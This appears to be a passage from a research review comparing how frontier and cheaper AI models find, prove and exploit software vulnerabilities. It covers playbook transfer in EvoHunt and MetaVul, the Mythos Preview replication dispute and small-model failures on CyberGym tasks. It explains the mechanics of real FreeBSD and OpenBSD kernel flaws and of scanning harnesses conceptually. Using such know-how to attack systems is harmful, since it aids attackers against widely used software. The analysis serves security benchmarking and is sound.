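| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's | 24 | 15 | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 | 4 | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's | 7 | 3 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's | 17 | 7 | 34% |

With GLM-5.1's playbook, the 27B model closed a little under half of the gap to its teacher, or 4.1 of 8.9 percentage points. It matched 2.4% of the targets alone and 6.5% with the playbook, while GLM-5.1 matched 11.3% with the same playbook. With GPT-5.4's playbook, it closed a larger share of the gap to GPT-5.4, but mainly because that gap was smaller, as GPT-5.4 matched only 23 targets. The share of the gap closed is therefore a poor guide to which teacher was better.

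Playbooks don't explain most of GLM-5.1's lead over the students. With an empty playbook it matched 36 targets, more than either student matched with a full one. GLM-5.1's own playbook added only 6 matches to its total, bringing it to 42, but added 15 for the 27B model and 13 for the A3B model. Perhaps the playbook mostly contained habits that GLM-5.1 already had and the students lacked. GPT-5.4 had more room to improve, and went from 6 matches to 23.

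Wang and colleagues also list which advisories each run matched, and the lists overlap less than expected from the totals. With GLM-5.1's playbook, the 27B model found 22 targets that it had missed alone, but it missed seven of the nine it had found alone. If the playbook made no difference, each of the 29 targets found in only one run would be equally likely to be found with or without it, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred. For the A3B model the split was 15 to 2, which is even less likely by chance.

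The evidence for GPT-5.4's playbook is weaker. The 27B model gained 17 targets and lost seven, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The A3B model gained seven and lost all four it had found without the playbook, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.1's own improvement is also doubtful by this standard, since it gained 26 targets and lost 20.

Some of these losses are probably ordinary variation between runs. With GLM-5.1's playbook, the 27B model matched 24 targets, ten of which GLM-5.1 itself missed with the same playbook. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a playbook may cause losses by steering an agent towards certain parts of a program, so that it misses a simple bug it would otherwise have found by chance.

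The odds above also don't account for how much a playbook might vary if the loop were run again. Wang and colleagues evolved each playbook only once because of the cost, and they describe the results as proof that the loop can produce a useful playbook, without claiming that it usually will.

The median audit cost about $2 with GPT-5.4, $1.60 with GLM-5.1, $0.80 with the 27B model and $0.50 with the A3B model. At those prices, audits cost roughly $12 per matched target with the 27B model using GLM-5.1's playbook, and roughly $14 with GLM-5.1. These per-target figures are approximate because they are based on median costs, but they suggest that the 27B model's percentage saving was much smaller per matched target than per audit.

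In MetaVul, every search also improved results on a model that was not used in that search. The table shows the gains on PrimeVul over the starting version, in percentage points of pairwise accuracy.

| Model used in the search | Its own gain | Model that borrowed the result | Gain for the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 11.9 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.8 | GLM-4.7 Flash | 7.9 |
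| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.4 | Claude Opus 5 | 14.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 |

Three of the four models that reused a method gained less than the model used in the search. Opus 5 gained more, but this was probably the easiest of the four transfers because Opus 5 is a later model from the same company as Opus 4.6. The transfer from GLM-5.3 to GPT-OSS-120B, which have different developers, gave the smallest gain, about 20 of the 430 pairs. Ceka and colleagues ran each search once, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the rows is due to the models.

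How the reported version was chosen also matters, because a MetaVul search can end with several. The search scores each version on the validation pairs for pairwise accuracy and for how well the model explains the flaws it catches, then discards any version that another one matches or beats on both measures. Each search left between one and five versions.

For each test, Ceka and colleagues report the best of the remaining versions. They didn't use PrimeVul to decide which versions remained. But if "best" means the highest score on the test itself, as it appears to, the published gain includes some luck. A team adopting one of these versions would have to choose before it had any such results. The GLM-5.3 search left only one version, so the gain of 4.7 points on GPT-OSS-120B, the smallest of the four, doesn't have this problem.

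Ceka and colleagues also tried some of the DeepSeek versions on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to compare MetaVul with earlier methods. Here they highlighted the version with the highest test accuracy, which judged 100 of the 430 pairs correctly, compared with 71 for the starting version. Choosing the version by its test accuracy exaggerated the improvement, but even the least successful version they tried judged 79 pairs correctly.

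With the borrowed instructions, GPT-4o got 100 pairs right, fewer than the roughly 108 expected from random guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-4o gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than random guessing would, which is half the time. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o got about 59 pairs backwards, clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the repaired one, whereas random guessing would get as many pairs backwards as right. With the starting version, GPT-4o got 71 pairs right and about 56 backwards, so the borrowed instructions did improve its ability to tell the functions apart, though it was still a poor detector.

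### Why the exhaustive playbook suited the students better

The two EvoHunt playbooks began to diverge with their first revisions. GPT-5.4's playbook is selective. The agent keeps a list of three to six groups of components that look worth auditing, compares them, and drops the weaker ones, giving a reason. It also has a separate guide for each family of vulnerabilities, which it opens when needed.

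For example, in an audit of rusqlite, a Rust library for using SQLite databases, the agent listed five parts of the library where outside input might cause harm. It suspected one function that placed a caller's text directly into a database command. The playbook required it to examine or rule out the other four parts before accepting that finding. One of them built commands in a similar way but checked its input first, and another accepted arbitrary commands by design. The agent wrote a test only after this review. The flaw was real and had been in the library for about ten years.

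A strong model can handle this procedure. The model has to judge which parts of the program are central, when it has seen enough of each part, and whether a suspicious function matters more than its neighbours. A weaker model may get these judgements wrong and drop the part that contains the flaw.

GLM-5.1's playbook leaves much less to judgement, so a student can follow it without deciding for itself what to search or when to stop. It directs the agent through every class of vulnerability, every entry point and every parameter, and contains eight reminders beginning "CRITICAL: continue auditing ALL other vulnerability classes". After each find, the agent must complete a checklist meant to stop it from fixating on that bug. Before it submits a finding, it must check that it has identified the root cause.

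The students' behaviour changed as this explanation would predict. Both reported fewer findings with GPT-5.4's playbook than they had alone, and more with GLM-5.1's. With GLM-5.1's playbook, the 27B model went from 256 findings to 406, and the share that the judge rated high or critical rose from 10% to 54%.

Wang and colleagues arrived at the explanation by reading the agents' logs and didn't test it separately. Rewriting GPT-5.4's playbook as explicit steps and giving it to the same students could test it. Another possible explanation is that GLM-5.1's playbook may have suited the students partly because it had evolved in OpenCode, the harness both students used. GPT-5.4 worked in Codex, which gave it more room for context before it had to compress its history.

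Which playbook was better also depends on what the user wants. Although GPT-5.4's playbook matched fewer targets overall, it gave the 27B model more working exploits, 17 compared with 15, so a team with little time for triage might prefer it. It was a bad fit by either measure for the A3B model, which produced three working exploits with the playbook and four without it.

### False alarms and missed flaws

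Wang and colleagues estimated false positive rates from a sample of 222 findings. The sample included only findings that the judge had rated high or critical and that didn't match the target advisory. Two people reviewed each finding independently and then settled any disagreements.

| Model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% of 17 | 0% of 25 | |
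| GLM-5.1 | 44.4% of 27 | | 44.8% of 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0% of 15 | 28.6% of 21 | 25.9% of 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.6% of 17 | 44.4% of 18 | 65.4% of 26 |

GPT-5.4's false positive rate dropped to zero, although with 25 findings the true rate could still be around 10%. Its playbook requires a working exploit before the agent reports anything, and GPT-5.4 produced one for every target it matched using the playbook. With the same playbook, the A3B model's false positive rate fell but the 27B model's rose slightly, and the samples are too small to show whether either change was real.

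GLM-5.1's playbook barely changed the false-alarm rate, but it greatly increased the number of findings to check. Without it, the 27B model produced 16 serious findings that didn't match a target; with it, the model produced 194. If the sampled rates hold for the rest, false alarms rose from about 3 to about 50, and real flaws outside the benchmark from about 13 to about 144. For the A3B model, false alarms rose from roughly 23 to 106 and real flaws from 9 to 56. These estimates are rough, and some findings may be duplicates, but they suggest that both models found many more real flaws than the match counts show, and that the playbook would add a lot of triage work.

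MetaVul pushed its models in the opposite direction, toward flagging fewer functions. The versions that survived the four searches cut false positives by 33% to 60% on the validation pairs. But as pairwise accuracy rose during the searches, recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, generally fell. On GPT-4o, the borrowed version removed 90 of 232 false alarms on repaired functions, but it also lowered recall from 57% to 43%, a net loss of 64 vulnerable functions.

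Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows the detector in the larger system. If people read every alert, fewer false alarms may be worth some missed flaws. If an execution check follows, it can filter out false alarms with little effort, but it can't catch flaws in code the detector has marked as safe, because that code is never tested.

Part of the gain in pairwise accuracy could also come from flagging less often. A detector that flags nearly everything scores close to zero, so flagging less can raise its score even if it is no better at recognising a flaw. This can't explain the whole gain on GPT-4o, where correct pairs rose by 29 and reversed pairs by only about three. For the four main borrowers, the gain in pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether they recognised flaws better or only flagged less.

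Localization, the ability to point to the faulty lines, also improved little, with gains in only 10 of the 40 new versions. Ceka and colleagues treated the lines that the repair changed as the faulty ones, which is imperfect because programmers sometimes fix a flaw somewhere other than where it begins. Even so, a verdict on a function is less useful to a maintainer if the explanation is wrong.

MetaVul's detector works with less information than an auditor would normally have. For example, if it were given only the picture viewer's copying function, it couldn't determine whether an earlier check rejects overlong captions. The test also covers only C and C++, so its results may not apply to web applications, which make up much of EvoHunt's benchmark.

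The test cases also differ in age. PrimeVul's flaws date from 2008 to 2022, and some models may have seen the repairs in training. That would probably raise their scores both with and without the new instructions, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the gains. The EvoHunt students are less likely to have seen the repairs, because their training data ends in April 2025, before any of the test advisories came out.

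### Transfer without an adapter

Anyone who downloads a playbook will want to know the direct gain, because a published playbook doesn't come with an adapter for every model. Wang and colleagues define this gain and describe a phase for measuring it, but they report results only for the playbook and adapter together, not for either alone. The adapter was developed while the student practised on training cases, so it might account for much of the improvement. EvoHunt therefore shows that a teacher's playbook can help a student when combined with an adapter, but not how much the playbook would help by itself.

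MetaVul measures direct transfer, since the receiving models got the instructions unchanged, but only for verdicts on single functions. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*. They refined five public security skills with the model gpt-5.6-luna on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. They then gave the refined skills, without an adapter, to four other models working in Claude Code, and tested them on 100 different kernel flaws.

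A run counted as fully correct only if it named the right function, the right statement and the right class of flaw. The original skills produced 121 fully correct runs out of 2,000 (6.05%), and the refined skills produced 224 (11.2%). Of the 20 combinations of skill and model, 15 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. The test was easier than an open-ended audit in one way, because the agent was told which files to inspect.

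The gains again varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 8.6% to 18.4%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 3.4% to 4.4%, or five more successes in 500 runs. The DeepSeek models' gains fell in between, with V4 Pro rising from 8% to 13.4% and V3.2 from 4.2% to 8.6%. Xue and colleagues conclude that the refined procedures generalise, but that their value depends on how well a model carries them out. This fits the trouble EvoHunt's A3B model had with GPT-5.4's playbook.

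Averages like these can hide harm to a particular model. In software repair tests reported in *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026), the same borrowed harness raised one model's success rate by 24.5 percentage points and lowered another's by 12.2.

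## Can cheaper models find the same vulnerabilities as frontier models?

Cheaper models can find some of the bugs that made Mythos Preview famous, but how many they find depends on how much of the search someone has already done for them. A public dispute about this began within days of the model's announcement in April 2026. Both sides often failed to distinguish four abilities that need separate evidence. A model can *recognise* a bug if it can explain what is wrong with a faulty piece of code it is given. It can *find* a bug unaided if it can locate the faulty code in a large program without hints about the flaw's location or type. The other two abilities are *proving* a bug with a proof of concept and building an *exploit*.

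### The two showcase bugs

Most of the argument was about two flaws that Anthropic had described in detail, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. In FreeBSD, the server that shares files over a network copies login data from an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking that the data fits. This is the same mistake as in the picture viewer, and a reader can see it by looking at one function.

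The OpenBSD flaw, which had been there for 27 years, is much subtler because each step looks harmless alone. A computer that receives data with gaps can report to the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of what is missing. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. It also compared positions using a subtraction that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are extremely far apart. Given an impossible range, the code could delete the only entry in its list and then try to attach a new entry to it, which crashes the machine.

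Mythos Preview found both flaws with Anthropic's simple harness, in which each agent focuses on a different file. According to Carlini and colleagues, it found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a working exploit for it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files, with no human help after the initial request. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Many later cost comparisons don't account for this, because they compare the price of finding a known bug again with the price of a whole search.

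### Isolated code, with hints

The best-known challenge came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. Each model got one request and no tools. Fort also explained in the prompt that the function handles login data from the network and that the data's length comes from the incoming message.

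All eight models found the overflow and rated its severity critical or high. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20B, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The same eight models varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120B explained the whole chain and proposed a suitable repair, and Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2 got an A−, Gemma 4 31B a B+ and DeepSeek R1 a B−, while the other four ranged from C+ down to F. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code robust. Size was a poor predictor of performance, since GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier" and concludes that a security company's advantage comes from its system, not its model.

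The hints matter a good deal. A model that already knows an outsider controls the length has half of the FreeBSD finding. For OpenBSD, the prompt suggested thinking about wraparound, which points to the faulty comparison, probably the hardest part to notice. Fort acknowledges this and describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. In a follow-up, most of the models also reported the repaired FreeBSD function as vulnerable, so even their recognition of the flaw was less reliable than the eight-out-of-eight result suggests.

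Fort also asked the models how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible plans. Nobody tried the plans, so they are not evidence that the models could build an exploit.

Some accounts of the test were less careful than Fort's own. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* stated that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with cheaper models, but didn't mention that the models were given isolated code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* explained that Fort had supplied snippets, but its headline would lead readers to expect that the models had searched for the bugs themselves.

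### From one function to a whole file

One objection is that choosing the snippet is most of the work. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 source files. If those files contained 100,000 functions and a model wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, it would produce about 2,000 false reports along with the real one. A test on a single faulty function cannot measure how often a model flags safe ones.

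Fort answers that a well-designed harness also produces snippets. This is a fair answer about snippet size, since OpenAnt already divides code by function, but it works less well for the hints. A harness can include a hint about wraparound in every prompt, which causes more false alarms, but it cannot limit the hint to the function where it matters.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection on 17 April by giving Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus the whole file and a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw. On the FreeBSD file, only GPT-5.4 made the vulnerable function its main finding, and it did so in two runs. Opus 4.6 reached that function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. On the OpenBSD file, Opus missed the flaw in every run. Qwen mentioned the vulnerable function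 in all eight runs but made it the main finding in only one.

Semgrep then repeated the test with just the faulty function and no hints. Its summary says that no model reliably found the correct flaw even then, but its tables show better results. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each identified the FreeBSD function's flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in seven. (Semgrep's text and tables disagree about DeepSeek's results.) On the OpenBSD function, most runs by Opus, GPT-5.4 and Qwen explained two of the flaw's three parts. The missing part appears to be wraparound, which Fort's prompt had mentioned, though the tables label the parts only with single letters. Only four of the 40 runs included all three parts, and in one of those DeepSeek still concluded that the code was safe.

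Semgrep's test supports the objection, though it doesn't measure Mythos Preview's lead, because Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview. Eight runs is also a short search compared with the thousand runs in Anthropic's OpenBSD search. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs would still fail all eight about one time in 17.

Three days earlier, another security company had published much better results for some of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Vidoc gave the model the file and asked it to plan how to split it into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the repository. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, and no person chose the one with the flaw.

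Opus and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Both also found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that could make it accept a forged certificate as trusted. Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models got only partial results for flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. The closest wolfSSL run identified a missing check in the right place but misidentified the rule the code was breaking.

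The difference between Opus's scores of zero out of eight in one test and three out of three in the other is some of the best evidence in the dispute that the harness matters. Prompts and scoring also differed between the tests, but Semgrep's own results improved in the same way when the models saw less code at once. Both models in Vidoc's test were leading public models at the time, so their success is better evidence about restricted access than about cheap models. The test also relied on someone choosing the file. At Vidoc's cost of up to $30 per file, examining all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel could cost about $1 million.

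### Scanning without directions

AISLE had published its reply to the snippet objection by 14 April, before Semgrep's test. Fort's *System Over Model* presents nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner in a single Python file of about 1,700 lines. It examines each file in a codebase separately. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. The scanner then sends a second request to look for vulnerabilities, using the briefing and some worked examples of common memory errors. Several rounds of sceptical review follow, in which the model can search the repository for text, and a final request determines whether the finding is kept. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

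Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file that contains the known flaw. Six models had three runs each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120B and the full GPT-5.4 found it every time, while Qwen3 32B found it only once. This test was much harder than the snippet test because the models were given neither the function on its own nor a hint written for this flaw.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines, using the very cheap GPT-5.4-nano. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had survived the automatic review. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the kernel as Anthropic's flaw, and the team reported a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. All the scans and experiments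 together cost less than $100 in model fees.

So a very cheap model can find real, previously unreported bugs in a large codebase without being told where to look, provided that people and probably stronger models sort through the results. Whether it would have found Anthropic's two bugs is less clear. Fort argues that a full scan would have detected the FreeBSD flaw as the one-file test did, because the scanner treats each file separately. But the finding would also have had to rank in the top 30 or 40 out of hundreds, and Fort doesn't report where it would have ranked. Fort also scanned the OpenBSD kernel and reported several candidate bugs to its maintainers, but gives no result for the 27-year-old flaw.

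Fort also had the other five models look for the 26-year-old memory error, and each found it in at least two of three runs. A very small model had discovered this bug, so it was likely to be one that small models can find, which makes the result less impressive. Fort concedes that nano-analyzer would probably miss much of what AISLE's full system has found in the cryptography library OpenSSL.

In May, Isaac David and Arthur Gervais of University College London ran a more controlled test, reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). They gave three models the files containing six of Anthropic's published bugs, with tools for reading code but no hints. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. In most failures, the model settled too early on another plausible flaw in the same file.

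The results list Opus 4.7, but the methods section gives the identifier of a model from May 2025, so the comparison with Vidoc's Opus results may be misleading. Kimi's results are more informative. It had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's snippet and got an A− for the OpenBSD one, but it found neither in six attempts with the whole file, although the tests may have used different versions of Kimi.

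| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, snippets | The function, its context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, function | The function | 31 of 32 runs, leaving out DeepSeek | 3 of 40 runs in full |
| Semgrep, file | The file | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split into chunks | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
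| Fort, nano-analyzer | The file, with a briefing by a cheap model | 13 of 18 runs | No result |
| David and Gervais | The file and tools for reading code | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

The rows use different scoring rules, so small differences between them mean little. But cheap models can clearly find the FreeBSD flaw once a harness has narrowed the search, and only Opus 4.6 in Vidoc's harness found the OpenBSD flaw consistently.

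AISLE later ran a larger test of the same kind, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered. With four passes per model, the best model found 65 of the vulnerabilities and the best open-weight model found 62. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of both showcase bugs. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. The test used no frontier model as a detector, so it doesn't measure how far cheap models are behind frontier models.

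These tests provide little information about the false alarms that accompany a correct finding. *HoF-Bench* comes closest, reporting three to four distinct findings for every vulnerability a model rediscovered, but only in files known to be faulty. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes another reproduction in which open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card found the target bug, but produced so many false positives that the finding was of little use until the researchers added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each flaw.

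### The same workflow with an open-weight model

Testing models on new vulnerabilities avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody can leak the answer in the prompt and no model can have seen it in training. Niels Provos, the security researcher who wrote the APNIC post on finding zero-days, did this with a framework called IronCurtain. In its vulnerability workflow, a coordinator agent decides which specialist agent should work next. The coordinator never reads the source code and relies instead on a journal that agents can add to but not delete from. Each specialist starts with an empty context and reads what it needs from disk.

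Provos began with the OpenBSD flaw and had a personal reason to do so, having added the faulty code in 1998. The workflow, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the bug by reading the code but did not produce a proof of concept. Provos then worked directly with Opus 4.6, steering it until it could reproduce the crash on a virtual machine. Since Provos knew about the bug and chose the code, this is weak evidence that the workflow could have found it unaided. The exercise did lead to better prompts, a better journal, and a rule that agents should test an idea on a small piece of the program before trying the whole system.

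With those changes, the workflow using Opus 4.6 found the media framework flaw that the APNIC post describes, though Provos had to help with the final end-to-end proof. Provos later used a gateway to run the same workflow with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. The code shortened a number that was too large for its allotted space, then used the result when reserving memory. GLM 5.1 also wrote a proof of concept and a test driver, and a memory-error detector confirmed the type of flaw.

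This supports two of the four claims for an open-weight model, that it can find a bug unaided and that it can prove it. It doesn't show that GLM 5.1 is as good as Claude, because the target changed along with the model. Nobody knows whether GLM would have found the media flaw, or whether Claude would have found the library flaw sooner. Provos considered GLM too weak for the deeper analysis needed to assess how serious the library flaw was, and switched to Opus 4.7 for that.

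An investigation used about 10 million tokens with either Claude model, costing $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM's tokens were cheaper, but its five runs averaged 27 million tokens each for the same workflow. Provos puts their cost in the same range as Sonnet's.

Provos also tried a small distilled version of Qwen 3.5 (one trained on a larger model's output), but it could not run the workflow at all. GLM 5.1 ran on Z.AI's servers, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with an ordinary workstation could do the same, as Provos acknowledges. The Qwen failure suggests that orchestration only helps a model that is good enough to follow it, which qualifies the post's opening claim that vulnerability discovery is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

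### Frontier and local models on Windows

In December, John McIntosh, a security researcher at Umbriel, published a more direct comparison, *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026). He started with an empty folder and a goal, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the agents worked from a reconstruction. They identified a new flaw after 76 minutes, about an hour of which was spent setting up the tools. The agents found two vulnerabilities in a service that runs with high privileges. Other researchers had found both independently, and Microsoft has since fixed them.

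McIntosh then had open-weight models search for the same flaw. GLM found it unaided, most of the others found it after a hint, and most built a working proof of concept. This comparison improves on Provos's by keeping the target the same. The successes with hints are harder to interpret, because the hints came from someone who already knew the answer, and a small hint can remove much of the search, as it did in Fort's OpenBSD test. GLM's unaided success is the stronger result, though "unaided" is a matter of degree for both GLM and the frontier model, since even the frontier run needed some human help.

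Other systems have proved vulnerabilities cheaply with models that were far from the newest. *Antiproof* (2026) reports reproducing the OpenBSD flaw for $0.46 and the FreeBSD flaw for $1.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Both bugs were already known, so these prices again exclude the cost of finding them.

### How large was Mythos's lead?

Early users disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding bugs. After it scanned the data-transfer program curl, curl's maintainer wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that there was no evidence of it finding more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. The maintainer also acknowledged that those tools had gone first, when there were more easy bugs left. XBOW (2026), a company that builds automated hacking tools, called Mythos Preview a significant step up over all existing models at finding flaws in web applications, and especially strong at reading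 source code.

Large numbers of new findings don't show that cheaper models would have missed them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if companies had searched as hard with them.

The answer also varies with the kind of flaw. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reported a test on web application flaws that let one user open another user's records. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5%, at $3.35 per run, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found only 6.7%. In *Beyond Fable*, the consultancy SRLabs reports that a small Gemma 4 model found three genuine flaws that far larger models had missed, and credits the prompts for this. A security team with a limited budget may therefore do better with several different cheap models than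 with many runs of one, and *HoF-Bench* provides some support for that. One pass by each of its four leading models, including some cheaper than the best one, found about 68 of the 95 vulnerabilities on average, slightly more than four passes by the best model alone.

Mythos's lead in building exploits was much clearer, at least at first. It built 181 working Firefox exploits in 250 trials, while Opus 4.6 built two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that Anthropic ran the test itself and started every trial from a known crash. The known crashes and missing browser protections make real attacks look easier than they are, but they don't explain such a large gap between models given the same test. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also found Mythos Preview ahead of every other model tested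 on three exploit-building benchmarks. None of the April replications tested this ability. Vidoc did not attempt the full FreeBSD exploit, and Fort allowed that exploit building might depend more on frontier models than discovery does.

Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted less than six months. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises an Anthropic test from September in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

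By then, frontier models had improved too. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five attack chains against browsers and operating systems, built by an internal research model that Anthropic had not released to anyone.

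## When does a method fail on another model?

A model can understand a vulnerability and still fail to carry out the method. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of the open-weight Qwen models on ten known vulnerabilities. In almost every log they examined, the model named the right function and cause early on. Many of these runs still failed because the model could not turn its explanation into a file that crashed the program.

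### Models too weak for the steps

The ten tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. The agent got the source code and a description of the flaw, and had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. The tasks therefore tested whether the agent could prove a known flaw, rather than find one itself. Every configuration used the same prompt and the same small harness, called pi, and ran on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory. Each had three attempts per task and two hours per attempt.

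Some configurations were quantized, meaning each parameter was stored in fewer bits to save memory. The table separates the six tasks that most configurations could solve from the four they usually could not.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Easier tasks solved, of 18 runs | Harder tasks solved, of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16 | 17 | 1 |
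| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 16 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 13 | 8 |

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the harder tasks require a 27B model. The evidence for this size threshold is weak, because they tested 4B and 9B models only in the Qwen3.5 generation, where even the 27B model at full precision solved only one harder run. The difference between generations is clearer. With the 4B and 9B models excluded, Qwen3.5 solved 7 of 72 harder runs and Qwen3.6 solved 8 of 24.

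A second benchmark also supports the idea that small models fail as tasks get longer. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a vulnerable repository and the advisory text. The agent had to locate the point where outside input enters, the operation where the flaw takes effect, and the path between them. An answer counted as a match if both ends were within five lines of the right place. In Claude Code, the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5 matched some advisories with short paths and none with longer ones. The 9B model matched 7 of 110 with short paths, 1 of 31 with medium paths and none of the 31 with the longest paths. The 27B model matched four of those last 31.

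Weaker models also depend more on the feedback a harness gives them. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 branches deep inside real C and C++ programs. For each branch, the agent had to write an input that would make the program take it. This is only one part of finding a vulnerability, but it has a definite right answer. In one version of the test, the agent had only the source code, while in the other it could also run a checker that reported how close its current input came to reaching the branch.

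With the checker, GLM-5.1 went from 1 success to 14, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 5 to 21. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the seven models tested in Claude Code, went only from 30 to 33. A developer who refined a method on a model like Qwen3.8-Max might leave out the checker's feedback and hardly notice a difference, but the method could then be nearly useless to someone using GLM-5.1.

Even with the checker's feedback, 163 of 420 runs across the seven models reached the right function but never satisfied the condition guarding the branch, and another 104 never reached the function. Instructions about where to look would not have helped the larger group much. A model may also be unable to run the workflow at all, as Provos found with the small distilled Qwen.

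### Repeating the same mistake

One task from García-Carrasco and colleagues involved a flaw in how the image program GraphicsMagick reads a certain format. Files in that format begin with a fixed signature, and if the first byte is wrong, the program rejects the file before running the vulnerable code. Many runs got that byte wrong. The error was hard to notice because the harness returned the same result for a bad signature as for any other unsuccessful file.

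The 8-bit Qwen3.5 27B submitted 243 different files in one run, all with the wrong first byte. From the 18th file onwards, its written reasoning repeated word for word until time ran out. Qwen3.6 27B made the same mistake, but after 27 failures it inspected its file byte by byte, saw the error and solved the task on the next attempt. Of the 36 GraphicsMagick runs, 13 never produced a file with the correct signature, and all 13 failed.

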